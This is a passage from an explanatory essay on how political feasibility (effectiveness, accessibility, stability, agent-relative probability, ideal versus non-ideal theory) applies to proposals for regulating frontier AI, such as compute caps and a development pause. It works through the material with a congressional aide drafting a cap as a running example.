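# Feasibility constraints in proposals for frontier AI regulation

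## What a feasibility constraint on AI regulation is

A feasibility constraint is a fact that rules out a proposal or makes it less likely to succeed. For laws on the most capable AI systems, many of the constraints under discussion are political. The companies that build the systems may fight such a law, voters may not care enough to back it, and developers in China may keep building them regardless of what others do. Other constraints are technical, such as whether a regulator could detect a violation.

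Suppose a member of Congress asks an aide to draft a cap on training compute, meaning a limit on how much computation a company may use to train one AI model. Before choosing a number, the aide has to decide whether industry opposition, voters' views and China's conduct will stay as they are. If all three will, the cap will probably fail, and a milder bill would be better. If any of them could change, the milder bill may concede a lot unnecessarily.

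None of the three is obviously fixed. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A month earlier, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) had criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers as much weaker than one that two House members had already written. A company that asks for regulation but bargains over its strength is a different obstacle from one that refuses regulation. On voters, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report a poll in *The strongest AI bills yet* in which respondents wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. As for China, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American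 models to learn from and less worth stealing. The size of that effect is uncertain, but if it exists, China's progress depends partly on American law.

### Frontier AI and the rules proposed for it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper uses "could" because much of what it proposes would apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

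They admit that this is too imprecise for a statute, and lawmakers have since turned to criteria that are easier to check, including revenue. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would count a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. State laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

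Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for singling out frontier AI systems for regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly to people who will remove the safeguards.

Proposed rules differ mainly in how far they intervene in a developer's work. Transparency duties require a company to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. Testing requirements subject the model to evaluation by the government or an outside body. Pre-release approval, which amounts to licensing, requires the company to get a regulator's consent before putting the model on the market. Compute limits apply earlier, to training itself. International agreements would extend any of these rules across borders. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an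 open letter asking the US government to support such an effort. The federal bills of late 2026 contain versions of most of the domestic options.

### Governing AI through its chips

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run it. The aide's cap is one example. The four-part argument below that compute is unusually governable comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits T. Hwang with pointing out compute's significance in 2018.

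They argue that compute is *detectable* because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is *excludable* because a chip is a physical object whose holder can refuse to let others use it, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies it. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. It also comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips at the time.

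Sastry and colleagues compared compute with data, algorithms and human talent on the same four properties. They rated compute "high" on all four and no other input "high" on any. These ratings are qualitative judgements, but the contrast is easy to see. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset for almost nothing, whereas a second chip costs as much to make as the first.

A government could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer chips toward some projects and away from others, or to enforce a rule. Sastry and colleagues use "compute cap" to mean a hardware limit on how many chips can work together at high speed. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that chips with such a limit did not yet exist. The aide's cap is a legal limit on a training run, so it could rely on reporting and counting instead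 of new hardware.

Both publications acknowledge weaknesses. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation, which makes that level harder to police through chips. Some specialised models also need relatively little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, so a cap low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also tell readers to be suspicious of the paper's authorship, since several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

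### Effectiveness, accessibility and stability

Whether the aide should write the cap depends on three properties of it, and people often run them together.

*Effectiveness* is how much a measure would reduce the targeted risk if a government adopted and enforced it. *Accessibility* is how likely a named agent is to bring the measure about from present conditions if it tries. *Stability* is how likely the measure is to last once in place. Accessibility and stability come from political philosophy. Guillery's *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* takes the pair from G. A. Cohen, who used it to ask whether socialism is feasible. An outcome can be accessible without being stable. In one of Guillery's examples, a person can balance a spinning top on its point, but it will still fall over.

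Transparency duties are an example of a measure that does better on some tests of feasibility than on others. They are clearly accessible, at least to state legislatures, since California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

The effectiveness of disclosure requirements is much more doubtful. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that the transparency AI companies had offered would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The signatories are advocates, and they were writing about voluntary disclosure, but their reasoning also applies to disclosure required by law. A company that publishes an alarming test result has met its duty to publish, and may then release the model unless another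 rule prevents it.

The stability of the state laws is a separate concern, because Congress could override them (preemption). The Great American AI Act would have done so in some form. ArcaMax quotes the head of one safety group who welcomed the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption.

A compute cap might well have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is promising because it would bind a developer before a dangerous model exists, but it would be far harder to pass.

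### What people mean by "infeasible"

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith roughly define a state of affairs as feasible if we could actually bring it about. Whether we could depends on which facts we hold fixed. Guillery asks, for example, whether proportional representation is feasible in the United Kingdom. It plainly is in the sense that British people could live under it without any change in their natures, but it may not be given that the existing voting system rewards the large parties, which would have to vote to replace it. Guillery uses "feasibility constraint" for the whole set of facts that a speaker holds fixed, and concludes that no single set gives the correct meaning of "feasibility".

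In arguments about AI regulation, "infeasible" usually stands for one of three complaints.

*It cannot work.* On this objection, the measure would fail even if it were adopted. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006), in *Compass Points*, called this a question of viability and distinguished it from achievability, which concerns whether anyone could put the measure in place. His example was central planning, which governments adopted but which did not deliver what its supporters wanted. An AI example is a rule requiring approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one such proposal and argues that the requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal body that would run it. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up with every new model, the rule would have little force, so an assessment of the rule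 has to include its budget and testers.

One feasibility objection is that a proposal will not be adopted. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 senators said none of the three AI measures under discussion in the Senate was moving, including a ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. This is a forecast about votes, which can change after new elections or incidents, and it has no bearing on whether a ban would do any good.

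President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made AI safety a concern of the federal government without needing a vote in Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration then departed sharply from that approach and set about dismantling regulation that it saw as an obstacle to innovation. The order was accessible, but it didn't last because it depended on who held the presidency.

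These complaints are about effectiveness, accessibility and stability respectively, and they need different replies. If an aide hears that the cap "isn't feasible" and answers that chips are easy to count, that addresses the first complaint, but the speaker may well have meant the second. The literature adds to this confusion. Heim and colleagues write that compute governance "is feasible" and support the claim with the physical and commercial properties of chips, which don't show where a legislator would find the votes.

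Sometimes the speaker means none of the three and just thinks the cap would do too much harm, for example by handing an advantage to China or giving a regulator too much power. Those may be excellent reasons to reject it. But as Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue*, whether a proposal is infeasible and whether it would be very harmful seem to be different questions. A harmful option can still be the best one available if the alternatives are worse, so it belongs among the options the aide compares, while an impossible option does not.

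### Two ways to misjudge an obstacle

Southwood describes two opposite errors. Ignoring real limits produces naïve or even catastrophic plans, and Southwood's example is the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century. People can also see limits where there are none, and then they settle for less than they should and let politicians off too easily. Avoiding both errors requires distinguishing hard constraints, which no agent can overcome, from soft ones, which can change. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) defends this distinction against its critics.

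Preemption looks like a case where the second error was tempting. In June 2026 the leading bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws, and a drafter could reasonably have concluded that any federal bill would have to do the same. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. No bill has passed, so the demand may return when serious bargaining starts, but anyone who accepted preemption in June conceded it before they had to.

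The opposite error is to write a rule that ignores an immovable obstacle. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A law ordering a developer to recall a model it had already released for anyone to download would meet the same difficulty, however large the majority in Congress behind it, because the copies would be on other people's computers and easy to duplicate.

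Political obstacles also depend in part on what people think is possible. Wright contrasts such limits on social change with the physical limit on how fast a thing can travel, which holds whatever anyone believes. If enough legislators believe that a compute cap can never pass, none of them will spend effort on one, and it will not pass. Their belief will then seem correct, even though nobody tested it.

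To avoid both errors, the aide needs to state exactly who could do what, by when and with what chance of success, and then decide which facts to hold fixed for this purpose. The next step is to check each suspected obstacle against its own evidence. These obstacles are lobbying, a lack of public support, the risk that rivals would not comply, and the technical and legal limits on governing compute. Only then can the aide compare the options, decide the order in which to pursue them, and estimate what would be lost by treating a changeable obstacle as fixed.

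## Stating who could do what, by when, and how likely it is

Nobody can check the claim that a compute cap "isn't feasible" until the speaker says who would be trying, what they would do and what would count as success. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offer a template that includes all three: it is feasible for an agent X to take some action to bring about an outcome O in a context Z. The aide drafting the cap might write, "It is feasible for the cap's sponsors in the House, by attaching it to a spending bill, to get it into law before the end of 2028, with the current president in office." That may well be false, but others can look for evidence against it, for instance by counting votes or asking the committee's staff.

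### The binary test and the scalar test

*Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes two tests for a claim in this form. The binary test rules out any proposal whose claim conflicts with a hard constraint. The scalar test compares the remaining claims. One outcome is more feasible for X than another is for Y if X would be more likely to achieve the first by trying than Y would be to achieve the second, given the soft constraints each faces.

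Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as probabilities. Let P(O | A) stand for the probability of outcome O given that an agent takes action A. Then:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- The scalar feasibility of O is the highest value of P(O | A) that any available action gives.

The scalar test uses the highest value because a weak attempt shows little about what someone can do. For example, a person can break a window if throwing a brick at it would work, even though staring at it would not. The resulting figure measures accessibility. To account for stability, one includes it in the description of the outcome, so "a cap that lasts ten years" is less probable than "a cap".

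The clearest hard constraints come from logic and the laws of nature. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income. Lawford-Smith also counts limits that apply only for a time, such as the most money and labour a builder could obtain this year, and limits that apply to one agent but not another. Someone who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese tonight, though others can. Serious proposals about AI rarely contradict logic or physics. Those that fail the binary test usually do so because the date is too early or the agent lacks the necessary power.

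Soft constraints lower the probability of success without reducing it to zero. They include the economic system, entrenched institutions, culture, and what other people are willing to do. Wiens objects that money, institutions and motivation are all finite, so every "soft" constraint has a hard limit at some point. Silva accepts that these limits exist but denies that they erase the difference between soft and hard constraints. A plan that needed infinite money would fail outright. According to Silva, political culture and vested interests block cheaper health care in the United States, and persuasion and bargaining can change those.

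Effort is not a soft constraint. Putting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but it doubles the money slightly less than half the time. Staging an opera to save a marriage might take everything a person has, but they can still do it. A sponsor may decide against a bill because it would take two years of work, but the work doesn't make the bill less feasible.

Lawford-Smith argues that political proposals should be judged mainly by the scalar test. A strict binary test would rule out good proposals that have some chance of success, and a lenient one would rule out almost nothing. The scalar test gives a probability that can be weighed with the benefits and risks, so an unlikely reform may still be worth attempting if it would do enough good.

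### Why the probability is conditional on trying

Philosophers have proposed other definitions of feasibility, and each fits some of what people say about it. Räikkä, Buchanan and Miller define the feasible as what an agent can achieve without undue cost. Southwood, who surveys the rival accounts, notes that Räikkä and Buchanan mean costs that are in fact excessive, while Miller counts a demand as too costly if it conflicts with the agent's own fundamental values. Southwood objects that a harmful option can still be possible. He adds that "achieve" needs its own definition, and that if it just means "feasibly achieve", the account is circular. Lindauer and Southwood also found that people's reluctance to call a very costly course feasible can disappear once the costs are explicit, which suggests that cost was never part of the meaning.

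Possibility-based accounts have the opposite fault of counting too much as feasible. One person acting alone could, logically and physically, settle the conflict between Israel and Palestine, but nobody would call that feasible. Wiens uses a feasibility frontier to limit what counts as feasible to what current resources allow. Southwood replies that if staying within current resources were enough, winning ten lotteries in a day would still count as feasible. Possibility also seems to be all or nothing, whereas people readily say that it is more feasible for a government to close a detention centre this year than this week.

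In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying, which differs from the plain probability that something will happen. They imagine a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss his daughter's hockey game. His going is improbable but feasible, since he would get there if he tried. Someone with no medical training who attempts brain surgery, by contrast, will almost certainly fail however hard they try. The scalar test adapts this definition.

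Their definition has a well-known counterexample. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and that a stranger is drowning among some harmless ones. Phelps would save the stranger if he tried, but his phobia makes him unable to try, so many people would say that the rescue isn't feasible for him. Hamlin worries more generally that the definition merely moves the difficulty into the words "trying", "hard" and "soft".

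Guillery's point that feasibility depends on which facts a speaker holds fixed applies to all of these definitions. A small party that wants a system of participatory democracy should probably take voters' preferences and the strength of the other parties as given when it decides whether to build a coalition among the current members of parliament, and the goal may then be infeasible. When it decides whether to campaign to change voters' minds, it can't sensibly take those preferences as given, and the same goal may be feasible. A claim that a goal is infeasible is therefore incomplete unless it states which facts it holds fixed.

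An aide can accept Guillery's point and still use the conditional probability, provided that the context Z lists the facts held fixed. Conditioning on trying also suits the aide, whose employer wants to know whether an effort would succeed. An estimate that includes a guess about whether the employer will try doesn't help with that.

### "They will not" and "they cannot"

Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as relative to the agent. Other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint on what an agent can do, but the agent's own motivation does not. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave the country, but Australia could not easily take them in, because it would need him to let them go. Similarly, a senator who says, "A cap isn't feasible, because I'd never vote for it," is announcing a decision, since the senator could still vote for the cap. The refusal is an obstacle for the cap's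 sponsor, who needs that vote.

Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, proposes an incentive test that an outsider can use to tell unwillingness from inability. A person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would lead them to try. Someone who can't bring themselves to approach a spider, but would do it if their child's happiness depended on it, was able to do it all along. Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act is wrong, since they may turn down any bribe even though they are able to act. Because the test allows even imaginary incentives, such as immortality, passing it shows that an act is possible for someone but is very little evidence of whether anyone could persuade them to do it.

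Groups are harder to judge than individuals, partly because some groups are not agents. If grapes will rot unless several people pick them, a fruit-pickers' union can take on the job because it has a way to make decisions and coordinate its members, while people who just happen to live nearby do not. Congress is like the union, and "the AI industry" is much more like the neighbours.

The condition on trying also makes the definition overstate feasibility as the group grows. Stemplowska imagines everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so the definition makes this highly feasible, even more so than a football team carrying out a planned move. That can't be right, because the hard part is getting billions of people to try, and the definition assumes that they do.

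*The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) instead derives a group's ability from what its members can do. The German army had the weapons and the access to overthrow Hitler, but any soldier who began to organise a coup risked confiding in an informant and being killed. Lawford-Smith concludes that the army probably lacked the ability. Officers did attempt a coup in July 1944, so "very unlikely to succeed" seems more accurate than "unable". The method is still sound, because it considers what each member would risk by going first.

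Members' expectations of one another make the difference even less clear. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, four furniture removers drop a piano on a child, and all four are needed to lift it. Each has a duty to lift his share unless he reasonably believes that one of the others won't. If all four believe that, the child stays trapped, and the company is to blame although none of them individually is. Four AI companies that would each stop training if the other three did could be in the same position. Each could truthfully say that it cannot bring about a pause, although the four together could.

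Southwood points out that some political outcomes may not need an agent. Democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea through a gradual change in institutions and norms, even if no person or body is in a position to establish it. A norm of caution could conceivably spread among AI developers in the same way. The agent-based form doesn't cover such outcomes, though this matters less to someone drafting a bill, who needs to know what the bill's supporters can do.

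### Non-ideal accessibility

Sometimes it does seem reasonable to let "they won't" count. Lawford-Smith, in *Non-ideal accessibility* (2012), tries to say when. A state of affairs S is *non-ideally accessible* to an agent if the agent's best available action gives it a probability above some threshold z:

max P(S | A) > z

Lawford-Smith claims that people are obliged to do only what is accessible in this sense. This is less demanding than the usual principle, under which people may be obliged to do anything they can do.

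An outcome counts as accessible if the chance of achieving it by trying meets a threshold, and that threshold falls as the stakes rise. Suppose a person has a 0.4 chance of finishing a marathon if they try. If colleagues have promised to give $1,000 to charity should the person finish, a suitable threshold might be 0.8, so finishing is inaccessible. If a kidnapper will torture and kill four friends unless the person finishes, the threshold might drop to 0.2, so finishing becomes accessible.

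This explains a good deal of the disagreement over ambitious AI rules. Two people can agree that a treaty has a one in ten chance and still disagree about whether it is "feasible", because one thinks the stakes are much higher. One objection is that the definition mixes up what an agent can do with what matters. Lawford-Smith suggests avoiding this by reporting the probability by itself and bringing in the threshold only when deciding what the agent ought to do. An aide would do well to use that version, since a reader who sees "one in ten" can apply their own threshold.

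Lawford-Smith also says an action can be unavailable because the agent has tried it often enough and always failed, because of a moderate or severe phobia or compulsion, because it goes strongly against the agent's personality, or because the agent believes it is impossible. Most of these reasons apply to people rather than institutions, but a record of failure applies fairly well to both. If Congress had repeatedly tried and failed to pass a law on frontier AI, that would be evidence that such a law was inaccessible, but leaving every bill in committee would not be, because Congress wouldn't have tried to pass one.

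A decision not to act never counts as a feasibility constraint on Lawford-Smith's account. At the Copenhagen climate meeting, the United States and China decided against cooperating with other states on emissions cuts. Cooperation was still accessible to them, so on this account they ought to have cooperated. Lawford-Smith admits that the account gives no guidance on the next best option when governments have made up their minds to refuse. Policy advisers will often need that guidance.

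### Feasible now, or feasible after a first step

A person who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today but can enrol in a class, and so may be able to speak it in two years. Philosophers call what someone can do now a synchronic ability, and what they can become able to do over time a diachronic one. Many AI measures are infeasible now but could become feasible in the same way. A government without trained inspectors cannot inspect data centres next week, but it can start funding a training programme. Whether anyone has a duty to widen their options in this way is a separate question.

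Allowing for later abilities makes it easy to call too many outcomes feasible. Every country could take some step now that, combined with similar steps by all the others, would lead to a carbon-neutral world. Lawford-Smith doesn't want to call that outcome feasible on those grounds, because it depends on many choices that countries could make but might not. The aide can therefore take the sponsor's own steps as given, but has to weight everyone else's by their actual probability. If the sponsor, by trying, has a 0.5 chance of winning money for inspectors, and would then have a 0.4 chance of passing a cap that depends on them, the chance of getting both is 0.2.

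Steps that are feasible separately may also not be feasible together. For example, a sponsor may have time to push through either a cap or a licensing law in one session, but not both. Hamlin calls actions that an agent can carry out together "co-feasible". Silva recommends assessing each goal by itself first, and considering combinations later, when deciding what to do. Otherwise, people would have to plan every other dish they would like to eat before they could say whether baking a cake on Sunday was feasible.

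### Restating the claim that a pause is infeasible

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Either claim could be true without the other. His three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. The second and third concern only whether a pause is desirable. The first is also mostly about desirability, but it depends on a prediction that authoritarian states would continue development, which affects whether a worldwide pause is feasible. Someone could accept all three reasons and still think a pause is feasible.

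The sentence specifies no agent or date. To test it, we take a "pause" to mean that for twelve months the developers concerned start no training run larger than the largest completed so far, and "by 2027" to mean that the pause has begun by the end of that year. The choice of date matters because if "by 2027" meant that the pause was over by then, it would have to begin within weeks of Amodei's essay, and the calendar would be a hard constraint from January 2027 onwards.

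| Restated claim | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses its own training | No hard constraint | No hard constraint |
| Anthropic orders every other developer to pause | Fails: it has no such power | Fails for the same reason |
| Congress makes developers in the United States pause | No hard constraint | No hard constraint |
| Congress makes developers in China pause by passing a law | Fails: its laws don't govern them | Fails for the same reason |
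| The United States and China agree to pause and inspect each other's data centres | No hard constraint on a basic version | No hard constraint |
| The United States and China pause, with limits built into every AI chip | Probably fails: too little time | Might pass |

"Infeasible" is wrong for Anthropic's own training. Amodei says in the same sentence that the company "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which presupposes that it can. Stopping might cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, but that doesn't make it infeasible. If the agent is Amodei himself, the willingness of the board and staff becomes a soft constraint. For an industry-wide pause, Anthropic can't order its rivals to stop, but it could try to persuade them, and its chance of success is presumably low but certainly above zero.

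The scalar test gives an odd result when applied to Congress. According to Silva, a health care bill needs only a majority in each chamber to approve the same text and the president to sign it. A pause needs the same. If "Congress tries" means that majorities in both chambers want the law and vote for it, success is close to guaranteed apart from the president's signature. Those who call a pause by Congress infeasible must therefore doubt that the majorities will form. That doubt is reasonable, since senators said in September 2026 that none of the AI measures before them was moving, but it treats Congress's own unwillingness as an obstacle to Congress.

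The aide should therefore choose a different agent, such as the bill's sponsor or a coalition of advocacy groups. The other members' views then become soft constraints, and the estimate is informative. The probability for 2030 can't be lower than the one for 2027, because any pause that has begun by 2027 has also begun by 2030. How much higher it is depends mainly on what might change in between. The elections of November 2028 will bring in new members and a new president, and an accident could change the minds of people already in office.

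"The United States and China together" is not yet an agent. Amodei mentions White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline lets the two governments talk without giving them a procedure for making joint decisions. The claim has to be split into one about how likely an agreement is if Washington seeks it, with Beijing's willingness as a soft constraint, and another about how likely it is if Beijing seeks it, with Washington's willingness as the constraint. Estimating how likely an agreement is if both governments try would repeat the mistake about the noses, since two governments that both wanted a pause would have little trouble signing one.

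The deadline can determine whether the constraint on enforcing a pause is soft or hard. Enforcing one by the end of 2027 with hardware limits of the kind Heim and colleagues described would require manufacturers to design the chips, produce them and replace the existing stock in both countries in about a year. That is very probably impossible. Four years might be enough, if work started soon. A pause that relied on reports and inspectors would avoid this obstacle on either timeline, but it would be easier to evade.

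So Amodei's first claim, read charitably, is that a pause covering both countries is improbable even if one of them pursues it seriously. He may well be right, but the claim is about soft constraints, above all what the Chinese government would accept, and it needs evidence about them. It also gives Congress no reason to think it lacks the power to impose a pause within the United States.

### How restatements go wrong

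The most common fault is failing to name an agent. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, argues that writers make a mistake when they assign obligations to uncoordinated groups of people. "We must pause AI" and "we can't pause AI" both leave the agent unnamed. Brennan and Southwood observe that people who say "we ought to" often have some particular "they" in mind, such as the management. The "we" may also change partway through an argument, which might begin with what humanity ought to do, move on to what one company can do, and conclude that nobody need do anything. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* recommends judging feasibility from the position of the agent who has to act rather than from an observer's. For the aide, that means writing about what the sponsor could do on Monday, and treating the rest of Washington as part of the sponsor's circumstances.

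When a claim about feasibility leaves out the date, two people can seem to disagree even though both are right. "A treaty with China isn't feasible" may be true of next spring and false of 2030. Leaving out the date also encourages people to apply evidence about one period to another. What senators said in September 2026 is good evidence about that autumn but rather weak evidence about 2029.

The hardest fault to notice is a probability that includes the chance that the actor won't try. Suppose a coalition would have a 30 per cent chance of passing a cap if it campaigned as hard as it could, and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. If forecasters see only a 10 per cent chance that it will campaign, their forecast for the cap is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 4 per cent. That forecast is correct, but if the coalition reads it and gives up, it has mistaken a prediction of its own inaction for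 evidence that action would fail. To decide whether to campaign, it needs the 30 per cent estimate, which must account for the legislators who would vote no.

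## Using ideal and non-ideal theory to decide what to hold fixed

The aide knows to list the facts that a feasibility claim holds fixed, but doesn't yet have a way to choose them. Political philosophers have argued about that choice since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. They distinguish ideal theory, which describes the best arrangements, often assuming that everyone complies, from non-ideal theory, which covers what to do when some people will not comply or conditions are unfavourable. Rawls and most of his critics were writing about social justice, but anyone drafting a compute cap faces the same choice. The aide can judge the bill by how close it comes to the best regime imaginable or by how much it improves on the present one, and the two standards can favour different bills.

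### Rawls's distinction and his test for policy

Rawls worked out his principles of justice by assuming that everyone accepts and obeys them and that society is developed enough to put them into practice. He still allowed for human nature. People in his ideal society respond to material incentives, for example. He admitted that the injustices people actually face are more pressing, but he thought ideal theory gave "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of them.

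In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described non-ideal theory as the search for ways to reach the ideal, usually by gradual steps. It looks for policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Suppose the aide's cap limits every training run in the United States. Extending it by sabotaging data centres abroad might be effective, but would probably be impermissible. The cap isn't politically possible if it lacks the votes to pass, and it isn't effective if developers can escape it by moving their training overseas.

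By "effective", Rawls meant effective at bringing society closer to the ideal, whereas someone who doubts that anyone can use an ideal as a guide would mean effective at reducing a present harm. People also disagree about what is "politically possible", because they disagree about whose refusal should be treated as a fixed constraint.

### What each contrast makes a drafter assume

Valentini, in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three disputes that philosophers had been running together under these names.

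One distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory concerns compliance. A cap drafted on the assumption of full compliance needs little more than a number. Drafters who expect some cheating also have to add inspectors, penalties and a plan for responding to violations. Valentini notes that full-compliance theory can still be used to identify violations, because it specifies what compliance would be, but it doesn't cover how to respond to them.

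Partial compliance also raises the question of how much people owe when others don't do their share. Following David Miller, Valentini considers three answers: exactly one's fair share, more than that, or less. In one example, Sandra is rich in an unjust society where the other rich people give nothing to the poor. She should probably give more than her share, because each extra gift helps someone. In another, Hugh already campaigns for reform five hours a week. He may owe no more than that, because the cause needs more campaigners and would gain little if he tired himself out by doing more. In a third, Jason could protest against the jailing of an activist, but nobody would join him, so he would achieve nothing and make enemies. He may owe less than his share. Valentini doubts that any one principle covers all these cases and suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their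 power.

An AI developer deciding whether to hold back while its rivals continue could be in Sandra's position or in Jason's. Its restraint helps whatever the others do if its own models account for much of the danger, but may achieve very little if a rival would immediately take its place.

Valentini also describes a dispute over which facts should shape principles of justice. G. A. Cohen thought that justice doesn't depend on facts, which matter only when people balance justice against other values and write rules. Rawls designed his principles for conditions of moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Jeremy Waldron adds to these the fact that people reasonably disagree about justice itself. Political realists, following Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, want theorists to pay much more attention to existing power, and some put peace and security ahead of justice.

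The choice affects how someone would draft a cap. A drafter who agrees with Cohen could work out, without considering Congress, how much risk a company may impose on the public. One who agrees with Waldron would take as given legislators' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and so might write a procedure for setting the limit instead of a number. A realist would also take as given the companies' influence and the rivalry between the United States and China.

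Valentini's remaining contrast is between end-state and transitional theory. An end-state theorist holds the goal fixed and judges each step by whether it leads there, while a transitional theorist holds the starting point fixed and looks for improvements on it. Two drafters could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about a cap, because it might be clearly better than having no law but not lead to a treaty.

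### Whether reform needs a target

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons (2010) defends Rawls's view that the ideal is the target and non-ideal policies are steps towards it. He compares societies to a mountain range in which height stands for justice. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak shouldn't simply walk uphill, because the nearest slope may end at a minor summit with a deep valley beyond it.

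Politics fits this picture in at least two ways. Reforms that are good separately can be bad together, as some people think is true of generous welfare programmes and open borders. An early reform can also make a later one harder, as when opening the borders reduces support for welfare. On Simmons's view, the aide should start by describing the regime worth having in the end, perhaps a worldwide agreement that nobody trains a system above a set size until outsiders have confirmed that it is safe. A national cap with a permanent exemption for today's largest companies might reduce risk this year but give those companies a reason to fight the agreement later.

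Amartya Sen denies that reformers need a description of a perfectly just society. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. People who would never agree on a perfect society can agree that slavery is a grave injustice and that abolishing it is an improvement. Similarly, someone who wants superintelligence banned forever and someone who wants it built carefully have incompatible ideals, but both could support a duty to report serious accidents.

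Simmons replies with the good point that Sen has answered a different question. Ranking two nearby peaks by height doesn't show which is on the way to the highest one. If early choices close off later ones, a drafter who compares only the options at hand could make a series of improvements and end up unable to reach the best outcome.

That reply depends on someone knowing roughly where the highest peak is. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), doubts that anyone does. People know a fair amount about arrangements similar to their own, which Gaus calls the neighbourhood, and less and less about more distant ones. The ideal is usually a long way off, so reformers often have to choose between a fairly sure improvement nearby and a move towards a distant arrangement that would be much better if they are right about it.

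Suppose a package of audits would certainly reduce some risk by 5 points, while holding out for a worldwide cap would reduce it by 60 points if it succeeded and by nothing if it failed. Holding out has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. If the aide can only say that the chance is somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent, the expected reduction is between 0.6 and 12 points, which could be less or more than the 5 points from audits. Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting suggests that estimates this vague are normal. Even people with excellent records do little better than chance on political questions much more than five or ten years ahead.

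Defenders of ideals answer that reformers can treat a target as provisional and revise it as they learn. Karl Popper had already objected that if the aim changes, the steps taken so far may turn out to lead away from the new aim, and the same could happen after the next revision. This seems to me a strong objection to sacrificing much for a distant ideal, but a weak one to consulting an ideal when the nearby options are about equally good.

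Gaus's advice has its own weakness when applied to AI. It relies on nearby improvements being fairly sure, which they may not be in a field that changes this quickly. An audit regime that suits this year's models could be of little use for models built two years later. Even a sure improvement may be small if every nearby option leaves a substantial chance of catastrophe.

### Wiens's feasibility frontier

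*Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens, 2014) gives these doubts about distant targets a more formal basis. Wiens starts from the production possibility frontier in economics, the boundary of what an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. On the frontier, a farm can grow more wheat only by growing less of something else. He extends the idea from goods to political outcomes, and from labour and capital to everything reformers use up, including money, technology, institutional capacity and people's motivation.

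A society can change its stock of these resources. For instance, a government might use political will now to create an agency that gives it more administrative capacity later. But it can convert one resource into another only to a limited extent, and whatever it uses on one project is unavailable for others. Wiens calls a stock attainable if a society could reach it from its present stock by converting and investing resources in these ways. An outcome is feasible only if some attainable stock would be enough to bring it about.

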